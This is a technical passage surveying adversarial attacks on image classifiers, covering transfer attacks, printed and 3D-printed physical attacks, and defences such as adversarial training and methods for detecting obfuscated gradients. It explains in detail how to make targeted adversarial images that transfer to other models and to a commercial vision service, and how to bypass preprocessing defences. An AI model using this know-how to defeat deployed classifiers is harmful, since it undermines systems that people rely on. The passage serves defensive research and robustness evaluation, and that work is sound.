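In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among four ImageNet classifiers. Two were copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. The third was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was Inception v4. For each attack, they used one model to alter 1,000 images with an epsilon of 16. The transfer rate is the share of successful images (labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) that a second model also got wrong.

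| Attack | Error rate on the source model | Transfer rate | Error rate on another model, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Iterative, non-targeted | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The least-likely-label attack fooled its source model over 99% of the time, but at most 15% of the successful images also fooled another model. This transfer rate overstates how well a targeted attack carries over because it counts any wrong label, and few of the images may have received the target label on the second model. In the targeted test by Dong and colleagues, each model left out of the attack gave the target label to at most 9.0% of I-FGSM images, even with an epsilon of 48.

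The last column includes mistakes that the models make without any attack. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of unaltered images, so when one copy of it mislabels 32% of the images made with the other, the attack has added only about ten percentage points. The two copies have the same architecture and training data but were trained from different random weights, which was enough to keep the transfer rate between them to 13% in one direction and 15% in the other.

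Raising epsilon increases transfer more than it increases success on the source model. When Kurakin and colleagues raised it from 8 to 16, each attack's number of successes on the source model grew by less than 1%, while the number that transferred grew by more than 20%.

Non-targeted FGSM still transferred better than non-targeted I-FGSM in a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026. With images made on ResNet-50, FGSM fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time and I-FGSM 36.5%, even though I-FGSM rarely failed on ResNet-50 itself and FGSM fooled it only 49.2% of the time. One exception comes from Dong and colleagues' tests, where I-FGSM images made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 slightly more often than FGSM images did (35.8% against 32.7%).

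### Overfitting to the source model

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's parameters, though they did not test this. With each new gradient, I-FGSM can exploit another detail of that model's loss, which a model with other weights may not have. FGSM uses only one gradient and follows the general slope of the loss, which models seem more likely to share.

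Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a classifier, with the attacked models as the training data and any other model as the test data. If the comparison holds, an example should transfer worse after more iterations on one model and better when more models are attacked.

Their non-targeted results fit both predictions. As the number of I-FGSM iterations on Inception v3 rose from 1 to 10, the success rate on other models gradually fell. When they attacked Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 together by averaging the models' logits, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.1% of images, compared with 26.7% to 37.8% when they attacked only one of the three.

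### Momentum

Dong and colleagues designed MI-FGSM, the momentum variant of I-FGSM, to reduce this overfitting. Each step uses the signs of a running total of scaled gradients, as in the attack on the "Alps" photograph, instead of the signs of the latest gradient.

With a decay factor $\mu$ of 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago counts one eighth as much as the latest. In tests, the adversarial images transferred best to other models with a factor of about 1, at which all gradients count equally.

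Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel value over four iterations are 3, −1, −1 and 2 (in arbitrary units). Targeted I-FGSM lowers the value, raises it twice and lowers it again, so it ends where it started. The running totals are 3, 2, 1 and 3, so MI-FGSM lowers the value all four times. Momentum thus keeps brief reversals in the slope, which may come from irregularities of the source model, from changing the direction of the steps.

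The table gives the non-targeted success rates for images made on Inception v3 with an epsilon of 16.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM, 10 iterations | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM, 10 iterations | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

MI-FGSM more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM on the other models without lowering it on the source model. Dong and colleagues measured successive perturbations and found that their directions were more alike with momentum. They suggest that the steadier direction may also help because it leaves more pixel values far from where they started, which gives the perturbation a larger L2 norm under the same epsilon.

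Momentum helps targeted attacks much less than untargeted ones. Zhao and colleagues found that adding momentum alone to a targeted attack made little difference to transfer. They think it steadies the direction of the updates but doesn't aim them more accurately at the target label.

### The logit loss and hundreds of iterations

Zhao and colleagues did much better by combining momentum with two other techniques. One randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The other smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, which approximates averaging the gradients of slightly shifted copies of the image. Random resizing was the only one of the three that helped substantially by itself.

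They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the negative of the target's logit:

$$L = -z_t$$

This logit loss has no softmax and doesn't include the other labels. The table shows how often the second model gave the target label to images made on ResNet-50 with an epsilon of 16 and a step size of 2.

| Second model | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
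| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

Attacks in earlier papers typically ran for 20 iterations or fewer. After 20 iterations, results with the two losses differ by only 2.4 percentage points on DenseNet-121, but after 300 iterations the gap is about 30 points. The longer run takes only about three seconds per image on a single graphics processor.

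The finding seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, whose I-FGSM images transferred less well with more iterations. The random resizing probably explains most of the difference, because it gives the attack a slightly different image at every iteration and so makes the attack less able to fit details specific to the source model.

The source model matters as much as the loss. DenseNet-121 assigned the target label to only 5.3% of the images made on Inception v3 with the logit loss and 300 iterations. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank in the classifier's list of labels for the original image. With the logit loss, the success rate fell from 83.8% for the second-ranked label to 52.8% for the last. With cross-entropy it fell from 89.9% to 25.1%, so cross-entropy would have looked like the better loss in a test with only high-ranked targets.

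Perturbations that make other models predict the target label often contain visible traces of the target. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size, the images showed recognisable features of the target. They also ran the attack on a plain grey image, with an epsilon of 16, and added the resulting perturbation to each of 1,000 photographs. When the perturbation was made and tested on VGG-16, the model gave the target label to 65.9% of the photographs, averaged over all ImageNet labels. The researchers conclude that targeted transfer relies on features that many models learn and people understand, whereas non-robust features are enough for non-targeted transfer.

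### What goes wrong with cross-entropy

Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the logit loss to the vanishing gradient. But their attack, like I-FGSM, uses only the signs of the gradient, so a shrinking gradient can't be the full explanation here either.

As with the plateau in the logit gap, the gradient's direction may matter more than its size. Once the target leads, cross-entropy pushes mostly against the strongest rival. Dividing the logits by a temperature inside the loss spreads this push over the other rivals. For example, if one rival's logit is 10 higher than those of the other 998, a temperature of 5 cuts its share of the push from 95.7% to 0.7%. The logit loss doesn't push against any rival.

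Concentrating on one rival label could harm transfer in two ways. Another model may rank a different label second, so lowering the score of the source model's leading rival would do little to help there. The direction of the attack also changes whenever a different label becomes the leading rival on the source model.

Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that a shrinking gradient is not the whole problem. They tested the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is the strongest rival's logit minus the target's. Without a cap on the logit gap, its gradient with respect to those two logits never shrinks, but it pushes against only one rival at a time. This loss did much worse than the logit loss at every setting they tried, and early in the run it was even worse than cross-entropy.

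Weng and colleagues varied the temperature directly but otherwise used nearly the same attack. The table shows the targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 after 300 iterations.

| Loss | Made on ResNet-50 | Made on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 1 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 2 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
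| Cross-entropy, temperature 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 13.9% |

At high temperatures the results approach those of the logit loss. Weng and colleagues explain that the push is then spread almost evenly over all the labels and nearly cancels out. On ResNet-50 a moderate temperature does better than the logit loss, so some push against the strongest rival labels seems to help. The direction explanation fits these success rates at least as well as the vanishing-gradient explanation does. Neither paper separates the two effects, and rounding errors in very small gradients could still flip some signs.

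Weng and colleagues got their best result for this pair of models, 82.4%, by combining a temperature of 5 with a second loss. This loss reduces the angle between the network's final internal features and its weights for the target label, which removes the effect of their lengths.

### Targeted transfer in 2025 and 2026

*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failures to transfer to differences in which part of the image models use to detect the target. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 placed its evidence for "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 responded to a different area. The paper's attack divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random in each iteration. It makes a separate image from each chosen block by filling the rest with a neutral colour, then attacks these nine images and the whole image together.

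This raised the average success rate of the logit loss from 38.6% to 49.7% for images made on ResNet-50, and from 2.1% to 8.4% for images made on Inception v3. It also raised the average for a stronger method, clean feature mixup (CFM), from 60.9% to 69.8% for images made on ResNet-50. CFM mixes features of other photographs into the network's internal values during the attack.

Transformers are harder to fool with images made on a convolutional network such as ResNet-50. With the logit loss alone, Zeng and colleagues obtained the target label on 2.7% of images for a Vision Transformer and 13.4% for Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows. Attacking blocks of the image as well raised these rates to 9.2% and 28.8%. Zeng and colleagues speculate that attacking block by block works well on transformers because they also divide the image into patches.

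The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows faster progress. It covers about a hundred transfer attacks, and its targeted tests used ResNet-50 as the main source model, an epsilon of 16 and 300 iterations. The table lists five of the attacks and the share of images that received the target label under each. SU attacks the image together with a random crop of it, and L2T transforms the image before computing the gradient.

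| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Vision Transformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

L2T did best, although its designers made it for non-targeted attacks. On Swin it succeeded more than eight times in ten, so a different architecture no longer offers much protection by itself. The Vision Transformer gave the target label less than half the time. On the benchmark's adversarially trained classifier, none of these five attacks exceeded 0.2%. (Another attack, OPS, has 45.2% there, which is close to the benchmark's non-targeted figures for the same classifier and may be an error.)

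SU and the logit loss look much weaker here than in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, where each succeeded against VGG-16 on more than 60% of images. The benchmark doesn't combine techniques from different categories, so these two attacks probably ran without the random resizing that Zhao and colleagues found important. Differences in the models' weights may also contribute.

Three of these groups also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect. Each used 100 images and counted a success if the target, or a label with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the service's list of up to ten labels. This test is easier than one that requires the target to come first. Zhao and colleagues' images, made on four models, succeeded 18% of the time with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues got 15% with a temperature of 5. In 2025,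 Zeng and colleagues reached 47% by combining CFM with the block method, using a single source model drawn from adversarially trained networks.

### Photographs of printed images

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work when they reach the classifier through a camera. They printed original and altered images side by side with an office printer and photographed the sheets in ordinary indoor light with a handheld phone pointed roughly straight at the page. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photographs and cut out the images. It usually lost 3% to 6% of the 102 images for each combination of attack and epsilon because it couldn't find a corner code.

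They measured the result with the destruction rate:

$$d = \frac{\text{images labelled correctly, then wrongly after the attack, then correctly in the photograph}}{\text{images labelled correctly, then wrongly after the attack}}$$

The table shows the destruction rate for randomly chosen images on Inception v3, which was both the source model and the classifier.

| Epsilon | One-step FGSM | Iterative, non-targeted | Iterative, least likely label |
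|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

At an epsilon of 16, printing and photographing undid 72.2% of the successful least-likely-label attacks but only 12.5% of the one-step attacks. The other 27.8% of the least-likely-label images were still misclassified, though not necessarily as the target.

Some of those errors would have happened without an attack. Across all the photographs in the least-likely-label test at an epsilon of 16, the classifier got 71.1% of the unaltered images right and 60.0% of the altered ones. The attack lowered accuracy by only about 11 points in the photographs, compared with 78 points in the digital files. FGSM at the same epsilon still lowered accuracy by 43 points in the photographs.

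Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks use subtler perturbations, which a camera is more likely to destroy. To find out which part of the process undoes the attacks, they applied simpler changes to 1,000 digital images with an epsilon of 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and iterative non-targeted attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-label attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of the attacks made with iterative methods.

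Blur replaces each pixel value with an average of its neighbours, so if neighbouring values have changed by +16 and −16, the changes cancel. A brightness adjustment preserves the differences between neighbours. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of a perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel.

In a small demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues also showed printed adversarial images to a phone app that used a different classifier. Some images changed the app's label from correct to wrong, but the researchers gave no success rate for this test.

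### Optimising over transformations

The attacks in the photograph experiment made no allowance for the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who does allow for it can make the target label survive. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an image $X'$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[ J(r(X'), t) \right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[ \| LAB(r(X')) - LAB(r(X)) \|_2 \right]$$

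Here $r$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over these transformations. The first term is the usual loss for the target label, averaged over the transformed images. The second term penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

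The program can't average over infinitely many transformations, so at each step it samples some at random and averages the gradients they give. A detail that raises the target label's score in only one version of the image then mostly cancels out. Random resizing in transfer attacks relies on the same idea, and attacking several models at once applies it across classifiers instead of transformed images.

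Athalye and colleagues first tested flat images. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random target label and attacked Inception v3. They then classified each adversarial image under 1,000 new random combinations of rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way), scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of these versions and the correct label to 0.9%.

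For solid objects, the attacker changes the surface colours, and the transformation renders the object from a random viewpoint. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the program can compute the rendering's gradient. In simulation, across 200 combinations of object and target label, the classifier assigned the target label in an average of 83.4% of views.

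The group then added camera noise, lighting and printing errors to the transformations and 3D-printed two objects in colour. They took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints.

| Printed object | Target label | Target | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it didn't give the altered turtle the target label, it often chose a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster". These results are much stronger evidence for targeted attacks than the images that stayed misclassified in the photograph experiment, because the classifier gave the target label to most photographs of the altered objects.

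However, EOT's perturbations are not comparable to those of I-FGSM with an epsilon of 16, because EOT penalises visible change but doesn't cap the change to each pixel value. A wider range of transformations also generally requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues say some of their examples look just like the originals, while others are noticeably different.

### What a high source score predicts

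Kurakin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with images preselected for a high score. The classifier had to label the original correctly, give the altered version a wrong label with at least 80% confidence, and leave the correct label out of its top five. At an epsilon of 16, the destruction rate for FGSM fell from 12.5% to 5.1%, as one would expect with high-scoring images, but for the least-likely-label attack it rose from 72.2% to 87.5%.

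At all four values of epsilon, preselection lowered the destruction rate of FGSM and raised that of both iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", combinations of exact pixel values that depend on one another and that the camera disturbs.

The preselected images may also have differed between the groups before they were altered. At an epsilon of 16, the classifier recognised 95.8% of the unaltered originals in the least-likely-label group after they were photographed, but only 81.8% of those in the FGSM group. FGSM's single step produces a confident error on only some images, possibly those the classifier recognises least reliably. An iterative attack produces a high score on nearly every image, so the threshold excludes few of them. This difference in selection could account for part of the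 improvement for FGSM, and the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the perturbation.

The 2026 benchmark also shows that success on the source model is a poor predictor of transfer. SU and L2T both reached their target on every image on ResNet-50, but on VGG-16 SU succeeded with 6.2% of images and L2T with 80.5%. A larger logit gap can improve transfer when the attack and the pair of models stay the same, as it did for the forensic classifiers tested by Li and colleagues, but a score of 99.99% on the source model is a poor guide to whether the wrong label will transfer across different attacks.

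An attacker can better estimate whether the wrong label will survive by testing the image on models and transformations not used to make it. That estimate can still be wrong, since the two printed objects kept their target label in 82% and 59% of photographs, compared with an average of 83.4% in simulation.

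## Classifiers trained to resist the attack

White-box I-FGSM fools almost any ordinary classifier, so researchers have tried to build classifiers that keep the correct label under attack. Training on adversarial examples has worked best, but it only protects against small changes to the image and somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Many other defences seemed to work only because the attacks used to test them failed for technical reasons.

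### The training loop

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues applied it to Inception v3 on ImageNet. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes 32 training images.
2. It attacks 16 of them, using the network's current weights.
3. It replaces those 16 with the altered versions and keeps their correct labels.
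4. It updates the weights to lower the loss on all 32 images.

The program repeated this about 150,000 times. It has to make new adversarial examples at every step, because each update changes the weights and therefore the gradients that the attack follows. For a batch of $m$ images, $k$ of them altered, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k} \left( \sum_{\text{unaltered}} J(X_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{altered}} J(X_i^{adv}, y_i) \right)$$

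With $\lambda = 0.3$, the 16 altered images had 23% of the total weight. Kurakin and colleagues also drew a new epsilon between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with a single epsilon resisted only that value.

### One-step examples on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues made the training examples with a single gradient-sign step towards the least likely label. The table gives the percentage of images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly. The last column shows an ordinary Inception v3 for comparison.

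| Attack | Unaltered | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 16 | Ordinary network, epsilon 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, non-targeted | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% | 25.9% |

The network did nearly as well against the one-step attack used in training as on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% against the iterative version with the same epsilon and the same target, hardly better than without adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure themselves. Testing the network only with one-step attacks would have made the problem look nearly solved.

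The two-pixel example shows how this can happen, since one large step gained nothing but small steps within the same bound succeeded. A network can lower its loss on one-step examples by curving its loss surface in this way, so that the gradient at the original image points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Adversarial examples still exist within the bound, and I-FGSM finds them by recomputing the gradient at each step.

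Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but gained no resistance from it. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### Label leaking

In one experiment, a network trained with non-targeted FGSM classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on unaltered images and 87.0% on images attacked with the same method at an epsilon of 16. A working attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker could leave every image unaltered and still be within the bound.

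This happens because non-targeted FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. The pattern of pluses and minuses therefore depends on that label in a simple, predictable way, and the network learned to predict the label from the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking, and they count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the correct label but wrongly when it did not.

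The effect disappeared when the attack targeted the least likely label, since that attack never uses the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more. For non-targeted tests, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the correct label in the formula with the network's predicted label.

### Training on iterative examples

Mądry and colleagues trained on examples made with PGD, which is I-FGSM with a random start. They stated the aim as a problem with two levels, in which $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

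$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(X+\delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier on the images the attack produces. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, but it searches the perturbations within the bound much more thoroughly than a single gradient step does.

The resulting networks resisted attacks by other researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a major conference that year. The network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of about 8/255, and over 70% at about half that. Only one other defence's claims survived the examination, and they were much weaker, with about 15% accuracy at the smaller epsilon.

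The main drawback is the amount of computation. If the attack takes 10 iterations, each weight update needs 11 forward and backward passes instead of one. A one-step attack needs only two, so researchers kept trying to make one-step training work. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews these attempts. Many of them suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses during training while it continues to resist one-step attacks. The Inception v3 that scored 74% and 1.5% had a similar weakness.

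Starting the single step from a random point helps. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for testing defences, lists a well-known network of this kind with 43.21% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. You and Lee instead change the loss. If $\Delta z$ is the change that the perturbation causes in the logits, then

$$J(X+\delta, y) \;\le\; J(X, y) + \Delta z \cdot \nabla_z J(X, y) + \tfrac{1}{4} \|\Delta z\|_2^2$$

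They use the right-hand side as the training loss. Its last term penalises any change in the logits, which makes it harder for an attacker to widen the logit gap with a small perturbation. They report that this improves existing one-step methods without adding much training time.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with all 186 adversarially trained classifiers in the public RobustBench ranking. The table shows the most robust classifier for each test as of July 2026.

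| Test | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10 the figure has risen from 47% to 75% since the 2018 tests. On ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on iterative examples, a classifier now keeps the correct label on more than 60% of the images. However, the bound on the perturbation in that test was only a quarter of their epsilon of 16. The newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024, so more recent ones may do better.

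Part of the accuracy gap between the robust classifiers and the best ordinary one comes from differences in architecture. On ImageNet, Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust classifiers with an ordinary one of the same architecture. The robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average, which is a large loss for someone who doesn't expect attacks. The differences ranged from a loss of about 20 points to a slight gain.

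### Targeted attacks and scores on robust classifiers

Carlini and Wagner made an ordinary Inception v3 output randomly chosen target labels for 99% of images, with an average epsilon of about 2.6 levels. With a bound of 4 levels, the standard attacks make the best robust ImageNet classifier misclassify only about 21% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the chosen label, so its success rate at this bound should be lower still, unless it finds errors that the standard attacks missed.

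Adversarial training should also make extreme scores for wrong labels rarer, because it penalises confident errors much more than narrow ones. If the loss for the correct label is $J$, the confidence in that label is $e^{-J}$, so no wrong label can have a confidence above $1 - e^{-J}$. A wrong label can therefore reach 99.99% confidence only if the loss is at least 9.2. If the average worst-case loss on the training images is 1, at most 11% of them can have a loss that high.

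This argument applies only to training images and to perturbations within the training bound. Stutz and colleagues still produced many wrong labels with confidence above a threshold when they attacked an adversarially trained network on test images. A robust classifier's confidence is harder to manipulate than an ordinary one's, but a high score doesn't prove that the label is correct.

A low success rate for transferred images is weak evidence that a network resists white-box attacks. In targeted tests by Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM almost never reached its target class on adversarially trained networks when it did not use their gradients, but it nearly always did when it used them.

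### Useless gradients

I-FGSM depends on gradients that lead towards the target label. If a defence breaks the gradients, the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation bound. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design necessarily causes it, and describe three ways it happens.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because part of the defence is a step function. One defence replaced each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a value of 0.53 becomes five ones followed by five zeros. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the list unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and I-FGSM has no direction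 to follow.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that use random numbers when classifying an image, so a gradient computed for one random draw can be misleading for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, such as an optimisation loop that a defence runs on every image before classifying it.

Numerical rounding can have the same effect without anyone intending it, as with the exact zeros in the ballot classifiers.

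Athalye and colleagues found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences and developed an attack for each type. For shattered gradients, they run the defence normally in the forward pass but replace the part that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For randomised defences, they average the gradient over many draws, the same technique that produced the printed turtle. For optimisation loops, they search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged. These attacks reduced four of the seven defences, when used without adversarial training, to zero accuracy. Two others kept 5% and 9% accuracy, and the last kept 55% on handwritten digits.

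### Preprocessing and label correction

Many defences try to remove the perturbation before classification, for instance by blurring the image, compressing it as a JPEG or running a denoising program. If $g$ is the preprocessing step and $f$ the classifier, the system computes $f(g(X))$. The attacker may be unable to differentiate $g$, but since its output closely resembles its input, Athalye and colleagues treat its slope as 1:

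$$\nabla_X f(g(X)) \approx \nabla_x f(x) \big|_{x = g(X)}$$

The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks with random target labels to reduce the accuracy of two ImageNet defences to 0%. One defence transforms the input, and the other randomly resizes and pads it.

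An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and a defence tested only against other attacks has not been seriously tested. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, blur and JPEG compression undid many iterative attacks, but those attacks were not designed to withstand either.

Label correction tries to recover the original label. On CIFAR-10, the second attack in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* recovered it for all non-targeted I-FGSM images, compared with 32% for blur and 5% for JPEG compression. Targeted attacks were harder to undo. On ImageNet, when the target was the fifth-ranked label for the original image, repeating I-FGSM recovered the correct label in 86% of cases.

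However, these adversarial examples were unusually fragile. The targeted I-FGSM perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.334. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value typically changed by about a fifth of one 8-bit level, so saving the image as an ordinary file could undo the attack. The same correction worked in only 14% of cases for one-step targeted examples, whose perturbations were about 70 times as large. To get a score of 99.99%, an attacker must keep running I-FGSM after the target label appears, which moves the image away from the border that this method relies on. The method also assumes that a detector has already found the adversarial examples.

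### How to test a defence

Some results can occur only if an attack is working badly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

| Warning sign | Why it points to a weak attack |
|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than many | An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can use every black-box method too |
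| An attack without any bound fails on some images | With no bound, any image can become any other |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses | Useful gradients should beat guessing |
| A larger epsilon does not increase success | The larger box contains every image in the smaller one |

*Auto-ART* automates one of these checks by comparing white-box and black-box results, with 0.15 as the threshold for a suspicious difference.

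A tester should also rule out poor settings, such as too few iterations or too large a step. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how many each attack needed to converge. Trying a different loss can also help, because cross-entropy and a loss based directly on logits fail for different reasons.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each classifier:

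- APGD-CE is a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It shortens its steps when progress stalls.
- APGD-T is the same search aimed at several wrong labels in turn.
- FAB-T is also targeted, and looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.
- Square Attack changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

The targeted components serve a non-targeted test, since any wrong label counts as success. A non-targeted attack mostly follows the strongest wrong label, which may lead nowhere, while a separate run for each target explores other directions. If $y$ is the correct label, $t$ the target and $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th largest logit, the attack with several targets raises

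$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so very large logits alone can't make the gradient vanish, as they can with cross-entropy.

Even AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in an unusual defence, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its robust accuracy figure may be too high. RobustBench aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

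### A defence from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers trained by trial and error. Half the time, the network draws a label according to its own probabilities, and the other half it picks one entirely at random. It receives a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under PGD with an L2 bound of 7.0, compared with 5.0% for the same network with ordinary training. On unaltered images, its accuracy was about two percentage points lower than that of the ordinarily trained network.

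The paper's other tests show that most of this gain is an illusion. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 limits the L2 size of a perturbation on a CIFAR-10 image to 1.74, so every image it allows also lies within an L2 bound of 2.0. Likewise, a bound of 16/255 fits inside an L2 bound of 3.5. A successful attack under either L-infinity bound is therefore also successful under the corresponding L2 bound.

| Attack | Largest possible L2 size | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
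|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, bound 2.0 | 2.0 | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| Sign-based PGD, 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| L2 PGD, bound 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.3% | 65.5% |
| Sign-based PGD, 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.3% | 4.2% |

The new network's worst-case accuracy within an L2 bound of 3.5 is at most 4.2%, while the L2 attack gave an estimate of 65.5%. The sign-based attack is essentially I-FGSM, so the defence offers almost no protection against it.

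The network also shows two of the warning signs. Quadrupling the L2 bound from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered its accuracy by only about two points. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network reduced this network's accuracy to 8.3%, whereas images made with its own gradients left it at 48.8% in the same test. This 40-point difference is far above the threshold in *Auto-ART*.

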